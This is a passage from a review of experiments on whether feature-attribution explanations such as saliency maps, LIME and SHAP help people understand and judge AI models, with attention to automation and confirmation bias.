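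The new definition still allows large changes in the model's output. In the examples shown, raw scores could differ by as much as 5. A drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148 if the other classes' scores stay the same. Two inputs can also get the same score for different reasons. The network that needs only one ear gives the same output whether a cat's left or right ear is visible, but a faithful explanation has to point to a different ear in each picture.

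## Experiments on what people conclude from feature explanations

The 2019 claim about confirmation bias is based on one experiment with 50 online workers. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps if a network relied on the object in a picture or the caption written underneath it.

### Picture or caption

Kim and colleagues collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a one-word caption to each. Without noise, the caption always named the object. At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one in about three pictures out of ten. They trained four networks at different noise levels and then tested them on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it had learned to recognise the objects. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption. For cucumbers, which of the two they relied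 on more depended on the noise level.

The workers had to make the same judgment from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps, for which Kim and colleagues used the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw maps of only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of object and method. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

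The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers did six tasks each, so the margin of error for the 300 judgements is about six percentage points, or more if each worker's answers tend to be similar. In more than half of the 12 combinations of network, object and method, the ratings either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong answer. For example, when the network trained without noise classified images of cabs, it relied more on the cab, but workers thought the caption mattered more. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

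It is unclear whether the workers misread the maps or the maps were misleading. In the later tests by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient maps often highlighted a text tag that the network did not use. If the workers' maps also highlighted the caption, a worker who concluded that the caption mattered had read the map correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, when shown identical explanations, had confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions. The workers were confident, but they reached opposite conclusions from different maps of the same network, because whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other method's maps did not. Some workers probably also disagreed about the same maps, but Kim and colleagues give no figure for how often.

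The experiment did not test confirmation bias either, because nobody asked the workers beforehand whether they expected the object or the caption to matter, or gave them a reason to expect one or the other.

Kim and colleagues contrast these results with those of TCAV, whose scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But no workers saw the TCAV scores, so the comparison is between a number and people's reading of a picture. The researchers also chose the two concepts for TCAV to compare. The study did not include occlusion, but covering the caption and measuring how far the class score fell could also have given a numerical answer to the same question. Kim and colleagues established the right answers in a similar way, by testing the networks on pictures without captions.

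### Snow, headers and poses

In 2016, LIME's developers reported a much more favourable result for a perturbation method. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

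The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

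Some of this improvement may come from looking at the same ten pictures twice, and no group saw them again without explanations to test this. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the results would look the same if the explanations had simply made them more suspicious of any classifier.

Another experiment by LIME's developers avoids the second problem, because people had to choose between two classifiers. One was the newsgroup classifier that had learned from message headers. The other was trained after the researchers had removed many of the words that would be useless elsewhere. This lowered accuracy on held-out posts from 94.0% to 88.6% but raised it on web pages about religion from 57.3% to 69.0%. Online workers saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, limited to six posts and six words per post, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world.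 They were good at picking the right one, and LIME helped more than a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Each variant of the experiment had 100 participants.

Workers without a background in machine learning also improved the bad classifier. They looked at LIME explanations of ten posts and marked words that should not count. The researchers deleted these words, retrained the classifier and showed explanations of the new version to other workers. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per classifier and considerably raised accuracy on the web pages.

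These tasks were easier than judging captions in one important respect, because participants only had to notice what the explanation highlighted. Anyone can see that snow does not make an animal a wolf and that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The workers in the caption experiment had to decide which of two highlighted areas mattered more, and neither was obviously wrong.

Faults that don't correspond to a particular part of the image are even harder to detect. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare face-recognition networks using maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers had trained one fair network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased networks on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front.

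Each participant made 32 comparisons. Participants chose the fair network over the one whose training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When the biased network's training images instead showed light-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose it over the fair network 58.1% of the time. Rodrigues and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for this preference, but their test treats every choice as independent, although the same people made many of them. It is safer to conclude that the maps did not help than that they reliably mislead. A network trained without side views of a group may still rely on the eyes and mouth, so its map may look normal.

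### Judging and predicting a model's answers

People may also use an explanation to decide whether a single prediction is right. *HIVE* tested this with nearly 1,000 people and four explanation methods, none of which uses perturbation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. The networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a picture with patches from training pictures and show the matches as the explanation.

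In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. In one reported result, they chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on.

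The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard by including many pictures of bird species that laypeople can't tell apart and by hiding the names of the predicted classes. Participants couldn't use what they already knew, so they had to rely on the explanations. In practice, a birdwatcher would see the predicted name and could compare the bird with a field guide. The results therefore measure how much people can learn from the explanations alone, which may differ from how well they would do with an ordinary app.

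Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations. This result does not fit the 2019 claim that such explanations fail to increase trust. The explanations seem to have increased trust more than they helped people decide when to trust the model.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. Participants studied examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then had to predict the model's output for new pictures shown without explanations. Someone who has learned from the examples that the model relies on snow to identify wolves can predict that it will misclassify a husky in snow as a wolf.

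In that study, the explanations helped much more with some of the three sets of pictures than with others. They helped people predict the output of a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, but not of a classifier of difficult ImageNet photographs. The study tested occlusion as well as gradient methods, so it provides some of the little direct evidence on whether occlusion helps people understand a model. Like the experiment by LIME's developers, it shows that people can learn a simple shortcut from explanations. Subtler rules are harder to learn from a heatmap. The heatmap for "tiger cat", for example, could not show whether stripes or ears mattered.

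### Which mushrooms to pick

People can make better decisions even when the explanations are hard to understand. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues asked people to imagine using a phone app to gather mushrooms for a stew. The app used an image classifier to rank the likely species and estimate whether the mushroom was edible. Participants judged whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. Every species had known lookalikes, and some of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

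The app also showed one group a Grad-CAM map and similar pictures from its collection. This group made more correct decisions than the group without explanations. Some participants in each group had read an introduction to how the AI worked, but this made no significant difference.

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an account of the whole project, gives the number of participants as 410. The team repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz in 2021, where visitors walked through an artificial forest and scanned codes on model mushrooms. Data from 328 visitors again showed more correct decisions with explanations, but not all of the earlier findings about self-reported trust recurred. The replication makes the main result more credible than most in the field.

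However, that study did not show which of the two explanations had helped. Most visitors who saw explanations told the researchers informally that they had looked mainly at the similar pictures, and the researchers thought that people struggled with Grad-CAM. So they ran a new study, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, in which 501 participants saw no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, similar pictures or a new "semantic" explanation that linked a heatmap to concepts such as parts of a mushroom. Overall, the similar pictures improved decisions most.

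The researchers had also sorted the explanations by the impression they gave. A reassuring explanation fits the prediction, for example because the similar pictures all look like the mushroom being identified. A concerning one gives reason for doubt, as when a Grad-CAM map highlights odd areas in the background. Reassuring explanations should help when the AI is right, by making users more likely to accept the prediction, and concerning ones should help when it is wrong. The similar pictures and the semantic explanations were particularly effective in these two situations.

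In the two other situations, an explanation pushes people towards the wrong decision. A reassuring map can accompany a wrong prediction, because a network may use the right part of the mushroom and still confuse two species. How much explanations improve decisions therefore depends partly on how often they look reassuring when the prediction is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Researchers can influence this share through their choice of test pictures, and here the team chose the pictures by hand and classified the explanations themselves.

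The similar pictures let users compare the mushroom with known ones, as they would in a guidebook, and reach their own conclusion, whereas a heatmap gives them nothing new to compare it with. Users' better decisions with the similar pictures therefore do not mean that they understood the classifier better. That distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what the classifier relies on, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid eating a poisonous mushroom.

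### Following wrong advice

Whether explanations improve decisions also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose that a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question and disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of such disagreements in which the AI is right. If an explanation persuades people to switch to the AI's answer in an additional share δ of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, the share of disagreements that end with the right answer changes by

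δ · q − δ · (1 − q) = δ · (2q − 1).

For example, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and an explanation makes people follow it in ten more, at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, they gain eight right answers and lose two. If the AI is right in only 40, they gain four and lose six. The explanation has the same effect on people's behaviour in both experiments, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. To help people judge the AI, an explanation has to make them switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can only detect this if they report switches to right and wrong answers separately.

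Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues did so in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an experiment published in 2026. Two hundred people decided whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. For each of 12 cars, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. About half of them also saw SHAP scores for the recommendation. The original model was 98% accurate, but Matschak and colleagues manipulated inputs so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

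On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one almost exactly once. About 38% of these switches were therefore improvements, so people would have done better by ignoring the AI. These figures combine both groups, so the result can't be attributed to the explanations.

The explanations had a small effect on harmful switches. The correlation between seeing SHAP scores and making harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.29 more harmful switches per person over the 12 cars. With 200 participants, a correlation of this size would often occur by chance (p ≈ 0.14). For helpful switches, the correlation was 0.039, or about 0.08 more per person.

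The paper's conclusion that explanations can do harm depends on a statistical model of what participants said in a questionnaire after the task. People with explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these attitudes went with more harmful switches. Once these attitudes were held constant, however, people who found the AI transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the units of the model, the total association between perceived transparency and harmful switches is

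−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) ≈ 0.173.

The first term is the direct link, the second is the indirect link through trust in the AI's competence, and the third is the indirect link through responsibility. The total for helpful switches is almost the same, at 0.174. So people who thought they could see how the AI worked followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

This pattern is plausible, but the experiment does not establish its causes. Matschak and colleagues varied only whether people saw explanations, and they measured trust and responsibility after the participants had made their decisions. Participants might have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed it several times. The path from seeing explanations to harmful switches is also weak. The coefficient from explanations to perceived transparency is 0.192, and multiplying it by 0.173 gives 0.03.

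Using an AI that is wrong half of the time makes an experiment a severe test, and few people would keep using such an AI. But even a very accurate AI can be wrong in most of the cases where a competent person disagrees with it, and those are the cases where an explanation can change the person's decision.

### Doctors with heatmaps

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence from people who would use such explanations at work. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Feature attributions appeared in 37 of them. The review counts how often studies that explicitly measured an outcome found a positive effect:

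| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the improvements came from the AI's prediction. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The maps accounted for only 0.8 of the six percentage points of improvement, and that difference was not statistically significant. When the maps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong in 31%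 of cases.

Other careful studies of heatmaps found little or no benefit over the prediction alone. Adding saliency maps to an AI's predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the system gave more detail about the tumour's location. The most realistic test took place in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so even a perfect explanation could not have improved their decisions.

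Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main count because researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. That matters less for studying how people respond to heatmaps, since a radiologist sees the same kind of picture either way. In another study outside the count, eye tracking showed that physicians did not look longer at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

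The review considers explanations by example and by concept more promising. Its strongest study of examples randomly assigned 118 participants to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that would change the model's prediction. Participants with counterfactuals reported greater understanding, trust and satisfaction. But Ud Din and colleagues note that the participants were not experts, and all three outcomes were self-rated. Two studies that reported better resistance to wrong advice had only 10 and 16 clinicians. They also changed more than the heatmap. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may help regardless of what the evidence consists of.

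Studies of prostate scans provide a closer comparison. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps located lesions badly. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting lesions. Another study, with seven radiologists, used interactive explanations based on concepts and reported better understanding, trust and scoring of the scans. This suggests an advantage for concept-based explanations but cannot confirm one, because the studies also differed in design.

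Most of this evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only about 15% at low risk. Little of the evidence concerns occlusion. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in the review, 45 were of gradient methods and 23 of perturbation methods, mostly SHAP and LIME. Only two were of occlusion.

### How much expertise helps

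The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI or about the subject make fewer mistakes. Before the first mushroom experiment, participants took tests of their knowledge of mushrooms and of AI. Leichtmann and colleagues expected both to affect performance but found that neither did. But in one study with 16 clinicians, showing them similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most.

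People who know machine learning can still misread explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more about SHAP and about a type of model that displays the effect of each feature as a curve. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. By contrast, 25 of the 27 students in the wolf experiment understood what LIME's highlighted patches meant. A SHAP chart is harder to read than a highlighted patch of snow because the reader has to know what a contribution is and which baseline it refers to.

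Subject knowledge helps when readers can recognise that a highlighted feature should not matter. A radiologist who sees a bright spot on a hospital's text tag knows that the tag is not a symptom. The same radiologist may learn nothing from a bright spot on a lesion, because it does not show whether the network classified the lesion correctly. Experts can also overestimate how much they understand. When 27 ophthalmologists worked with six kinds of AI output, they often rated their understanding higher than their results on comprehension questions. Studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation is clear will therefore tend to overestimate how much the clinicians have learned from it.

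## Experiments on confirmation bias

Clinicians who read a heatmap already have beliefs about what a good model should rely on. Giovanni Cinà and colleagues give an example in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. A clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from medical images, and several explanations highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, so the clinician recognises it and assumes the model does too. That assumption may change how much the clinician trusts the model and how they treat patients.

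The heatmaps show only that this part of the image affected the output. The model could have produced the same maps by responding to:

- the brightness of the liver, which also depends on the scanner and its settings
- the size or outline of the liver, whatever it contains
- a texture that other liver diseases can also produce
- marks that a technician left on the image while measuring the liver

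Any of these could coincide with fatty liver in one hospital's images and fail to do so in another's.

### What counts as confirmation bias

The clinician could be wrong about the model without being biased, and could also be biased in other ways. Different experiments are needed to detect each case:

| What the clinician does | Name | What an experiment has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the map as proof of "fatty liver", but would have dismissed an equally strong map that pointed elsewhere | Confirmation bias | Reactions to explanations that agree and that conflict with an earlier belief |
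| Gives up a correct diagnosis because the model disagrees | Automation bias | Decisions after right and after wrong advice |
| Takes the map for an accurate account of the model because it makes medical sense | Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness | Reactions to faithful and unfaithful explanations that look equally sensible |
| Distrusts a model whose maps highlight a hospital's text tag | Reasonable use of prior knowledge | Judgements of the model with and without that knowledge |

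To show confirmation bias, researchers have to know people's beliefs beforehand, present some explanations that agree with those beliefs and some that conflict with them, and find that people adjust their beliefs more in response to agreement than the evidence justifies.

This last condition is hard to meet, because it can be reasonable to give less weight to explanations that conflict with one's beliefs. Suppose a property expert is 90% sure that a balcony raises an apartment's price. She thinks an explanation tool is equally likely to be good (it gets the direction of the effect right 90% of the time) or useless (it is right half the time). If the tool indicates that the balcony raised the price, the probability that the tool is good rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If it indicates the opposite, the probability falls to 0.26. She should therefore trust the tool more when it agrees with her, and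 she is biased only if her trust shifts by more than this.

The belief can be about the model or about the world. The clinician draws a conclusion about the model, as did the people Ghorbani and colleagues had in mind in 2019. But someone who sees that a balcony raised a model's predicted price may instead draw a conclusion about the property market. Most of the experimental evidence concerns beliefs about the world.

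### Investors and property experts

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran two experiments that paid participants more for better decisions. In the first, 607 people recruited online played investors. They could keep 10 monetary units or lend them to a borrower and end up with either 20 or nothing. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

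Participants made ten decisions alone and then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. They then decided again about the original ten borrowers, without help. During the 20 decisions with predictions, 301 of the participants also saw LIME scores, drawn as green bars for traits that counted towards a prediction of repayment and red bars for traits that counted against it. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz explain in their *Supplementary material* that they chose traits about which they expected people to have no strong beliefs. Participants nevertheless relied heavily on agreeableness from the start.

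Nobody asked the investors what they believed. Bauer and colleagues inferred it from how strongly each trait predicted a decision to invest. The LIME bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment and patience heavily for it, as participants already tended to assume, and that agreeableness hardly mattered. Compared with seeing predictions alone, seeing the bars changed the weight of these traits as follows:

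| Trait | With LIME visible | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | −45% | no significant change |

Participants therefore kept what agreed with their beliefs and returned to their old view of agreeableness once the bars were gone. This looks like confirmation bias, but people may simply remember a long bar better than a missing one. A change that is not statistically significant may also still be real.

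The explanations made decisions worse. Both groups had made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time on their own. With help, the share was 63.1% for the group given only predictions and 57.5% for the group also given LIME explanations, and a similar gap remained after the help ended. Most of the loss involved very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants with LIME refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without it. The LIME group seems to have counted competitiveness twice, since the prediction already took it into account.

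Competitiveness was a poor guide to repayment, because 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the rest. At these rates, someone who always invested would have been right almost 80% of the time, more often than either group of participants or the model, which was right 69.3% of the time. Anything that made participants more cautious would therefore have lowered their score, so the size of the loss is specific to this game.

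The second experiment measured beliefs directly in 153 people from the German property industry, who had an average of 13.8 years of experience. They estimated prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in city, balcony and the district's share of Green voters. Each expert used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or subtracted, and rated their confidence. They then priced eight other apartments without help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and its SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they set the sliders again for the original apartments.

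The average belief changed by €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with SHAP values. To find out whether this adjustment was unequal, Bauer and colleagues fitted the equation

new belief = a · old belief + b · SHAP value + other terms,

where b measures how strongly the explanation pulls the belief towards it. They counted an explanation as agreeing with a belief if both had the same sign, which was true about half the time. The estimates of b were:

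| Old beliefs | Conflicting explanation | Agreeing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A SHAP value of €500 thus contributed about €235 to the new belief if it agreed with the old one and about €150 if it conflicted. Confidence in the old belief made no difference to the effect of agreeing explanations but seemed to weaken the effect of conflicting ones. This weakening is uncertain, because the difference between agreeing and conflicting explanations was 0.30 for confident beliefs and 0.11 for the others, and the gap of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.12 if the two estimates are independent. All these figures come from the 59 experts who saw explanations.

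Bauer and colleagues argue that rational people would give explanations the same weight whether or not they agreed with them. That holds if people know how reliable the explanations are, but these experts got no feedback on the model's accuracy. As in the balcony example, some of them may reasonably have concluded from a conflicting explanation that the tool was poor. The experiment clearly shows that people adjust unequally, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is irrational.

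The experts also applied their new beliefs to a market on which the model had not been trained. At the end, each priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without help. In districts with few Green voters, the average estimate was €3,140 among experts who had seen SHAP values earlier and €4,752 among those who had received no help earlier. In districts with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €5,231, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

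### Counsellors at an employment agency

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied counsellors doing their ordinary work at a public employment agency in a European country. From October 2019 to June 2020, the counsellors used a model that rated newly registered people's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. They could keep or change the rating, and then stated their confidence in the final one on a scale from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important, while those at three others saw only the rating.

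Wan and colleagues did not ask counsellors which features they considered important. They used a regression to find the seven features that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. For each case, they counted how many of these were among SHAP's top six, even where the counsellor had not seen the SHAP list. The effect they looked for was

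(confidence with large overlap − confidence with small overlap, SHAP shown)
− (the same difference, SHAP not shown).

The effects were modest on a five-point scale. When Wan and colleagues compared cases with at least four shared features to cases with none, the effect was 0.284 points. It fell to 0.078 when the comparison group included cases with one shared feature, and to 0.028 when it included cases with two. They also compared cases with at least two shared features to cases with none, counting only features that had led counsellors to overrule the model. The effect was 0.265 for features that led counsellors to raise the risk rating and 0.099 for features that led them to lower it.

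Small differences in confidence could still matter when resources are scarce. Suppose the model rates two people as high-risk and the agency can offer extra support to only one. A counsellor may choose the person whose explanation mentions age because that rating feels more certain, even though the two ratings are the same.

The study has a realistic setting, but its evidence of bias is weak. The counsellors' supposed prior beliefs come from ratings they gave after seeing the model's rating, so these beliefs may partly reflect the model. The comparison also measures confidence, not accuracy. People have good reason to be more confident when a second source agrees with them, so showing that the extra confidence was unjustified would require comparing it with how often the ratings proved right.

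The small number of job centres is a further problem. Wan and colleagues assigned explanations to whole centres but calculated significance by reshuffling individual cases. Six centres can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a one-sided test that reshuffled centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. They reply that differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grows with overlap. The effect did grow with overlap in most of their comparisons, but not when counsellors lowered the rating.

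### Predicting what a model will answer

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) measured what people expected of a model, so their study is closer to the clinician's problem. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable instead of whether it is logical. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this valid argument more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds.

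González and colleagues suspected that a similar bias distorts tests of explanations. If a model is usually right, people can predict its answers by working out the correct answer themselves, without using the explanation. To separate these two ways of predicting, the researchers trained one language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages correctly, and another to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. The second model was nearly always wrong, but it followed a simple rule.

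In the experiment, 123 online workers tried to predict which words a model would choose, and saw its actual answer after each attempt. Some saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words with the highest scores from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, so the results do not directly concern perturbation methods. After the first 15 examples, which served as practice, the workers' choices matched the model's answer and the correct answer this often:

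| Model and explanation | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, none | 45% | 46% |
| Good model, Integrated Gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good model, plain gradient | 79% | 81% |
| Bad model, none | 16% | 48% |
| Bad model, Integrated Gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Bad model, plain gradient | 69% | 6% |

Without explanations, workers kept predicting that the bad model would answer correctly, even though they had repeatedly seen it answer differently. With explanations, they did so far less often. This counts against the idea that people only read their existing beliefs into explanations, because the explanations helped workers set those beliefs aside. However, the highlighted words could include the model's answer, so workers may have copied it without understanding the rule. González and colleagues also did not ask workers what they believed beforehand, and used the correct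 answer as a substitute for those beliefs.

The choice of model also changed which method looked better. Integrated Gradients had a small lead for the good model, and plain gradients had a clear lead for the bad one. In a second experiment, 48 workers saw explanations from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When a good model was paired with one that followed the last-word rule, the workers were right 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When the good model was instead paired with a mediocre one, the figures were 85% and 52%.

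González and colleagues suggest that workers could no longer rely on their beliefs when both models behaved more or less sensibly. But this does not explain why the workers still did well with plain gradients. About half of the workers' comments on Integrated Gradients in this comparison described the highlighted words as irrelevant, so those explanations may have been harder to use.

### How little of this concerns heatmaps

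None of these experiments used images. The 2018 experiment with captioned pictures did use heatmaps, but it did not measure what its workers expected. In their 2023 review of related work, Cinà and colleagues called empirical research on confirmation bias in this field scarce, and they cited only Wan's and Bauer's experiments as finding such bias.

Heatmaps may leave more room for confirmation bias than bar charts with labelled features, because viewers have to work out which feature the colour refers to. If the liver is highlighted in a scan, for example, the colour could stand for fat, brightness or shape. To test this, researchers could tell one group of clinicians that a model probably detects fat and another that it probably responds to brightness, then show both groups the same heatmaps. If the maps fit both accounts equally well but each group became more certain of the one it had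 been told, that would be confirmation bias.

### Writing the hypothesis down first

Cinà and colleagues propose that users state what they think the model does as an exact rule and let a program check the explanations against it. They call agreement between the rule and the explanations a semantic match. A rule has the form "if A, then B", where A specifies the inputs it applies to and B specifies what the explanation should look like.

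The experiment used MALeViC, a collection of artificial pictures with four to nine coloured shapes. A network classified the single red shape as big or small compared with the others, and was right 91.5% of the time. One hypothesis was that the red shape receives at least 10% of the total SHAP score. To compute this share, the program added up the absolute pixel scores inside a box around the red shape and divided by the sum for the whole picture.

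Suppose this share is 40%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% in five pictures. Two of the five meet the threshold, so the hypothesis holds for 40% of them. This percentage does not measure how far the others fall below the threshold, so Cinà and colleagues add two measures. Both use one picture that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference and define the distance between two pictures as the difference between their shares.

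The first measure is the median distance from the reference, which is small if most explanations resemble the reference. With the 12% picture as the reference, the distances are 28, 0, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points, and the median is 6. With the 40% picture, they are 0, 28, 32, 34 and 36, and the median is 32. The second measure, AUC, is the probability that a picture that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that does not. It is 0.5 with the 12% picture as the reference and 1 with the 40% picture. Because the choice of reference matters so much, Cinà and colleagues repeat the calculation with every picture that satisfies the hypothesis.

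On the real data, AUC was high and the median distances were around 6 points. The red shape received a limited share of the score in all the explanations. Cinà and colleagues then tested the red, largest and smallest shapes together, because only these determine the correct answer. The three shapes usually received less than half of the total score, and they concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations.

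This conclusion is too strong. Identifying the largest shape requires comparing it with the others, so even a network that solves the task properly may give the other shapes some importance. A high AUC is also weak support for a hypothesis here, because the program uses the same share both to decide which pictures satisfy the hypothesis and to measure the distances between them.

A test on text is more convincing because the researchers knew which sentence the biased model should rely on. They had trained it on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of a passage, and had trained a second language model on questions whose answers were spread across sentences. The first sentence received about half of the SHAP score or more in the biased model, but most often between 10% and 20% in the other, so the procedure could distinguish the two models.

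Users who write down a hypothesis can still be biased if they can keep revising the test. In an experiment on tabular data, Cinà and colleagues first found a median distance of 0.20, which they considered too large for a good match. They then removed an irrelevant feature from the distance measure, which reduced the median to 0.09, and concluded that the match was reasonable. They had a good reason for the change, but a user who wants to see a match could also find a reason to change the measure. Fixing the threshold and the distance measure in advance, or checking a revised test on new data, would limit this bias.

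The procedure also does not settle the liver example if the hypothesis is only about location. "The liver receives at least half of the score" could be true whether the model responds to fat, brightness or size. Testing a better hypothesis would involve comparing fatty livers with equally bright healthy ones, and someone would have to find and label those images. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes faithful explanations, and they tested it only with SHAP. They did not test it with users, so it is unknown whether it reduces users' confirmation bias.

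### Asking for a judgement first and showing the other side

A simpler remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the explanation, so that they can compare the two. Several of the experiments did this. The property experts stated their beliefs in euros before seeing any SHAP values, and still adjusted unequally. In the used-car experiment of 2026, participants gave their own answer before each recommendation, and still made more harmful switches than helpful ones. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little, or it may have done harm if people hold more firmly to a belief they have just stated.

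The results of González and colleagues suggest that people also need feedback. Workers with explanations became more accurate after seeing the model's real answer to about 15 examples, while those without explanations did not improve. Bauer and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback on outcomes in either experiment and recommend studying its effect.

Another remedy is to show evidence against the prediction as well as for it. The employment agency's display often left out the evidence against. It listed only features that raised the risk for a high-risk rating, and only those that lowered it for a low-risk rating. Someone with several advantages could therefore get the same list as someone with none. But showing both sides is not enough on its own, since the investors saw green and red bars for all ten traits and still gave too much weight to competitiveness. One of the small medical studies,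 which presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, did report better resistance to wrong advice.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers discuss explanations that conflict with employees' beliefs and present the arguments for those explanations. They also suggest global explanations, which might stop people from picking out the individual cases that suit them. Wan and colleagues would discourage users from treating explanations of a model as accounts of real-world causes, and would monitor users' confidence as well as the model. None of these studies tested such measures.

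Wan and colleagues also propose showing users past cases with their outcomes, so that they start with more accurate beliefs. In the investment game, participants would have learned that very competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others, so they would have had no mistaken belief for the red bars to reinforce.

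## How concept-based explanations work

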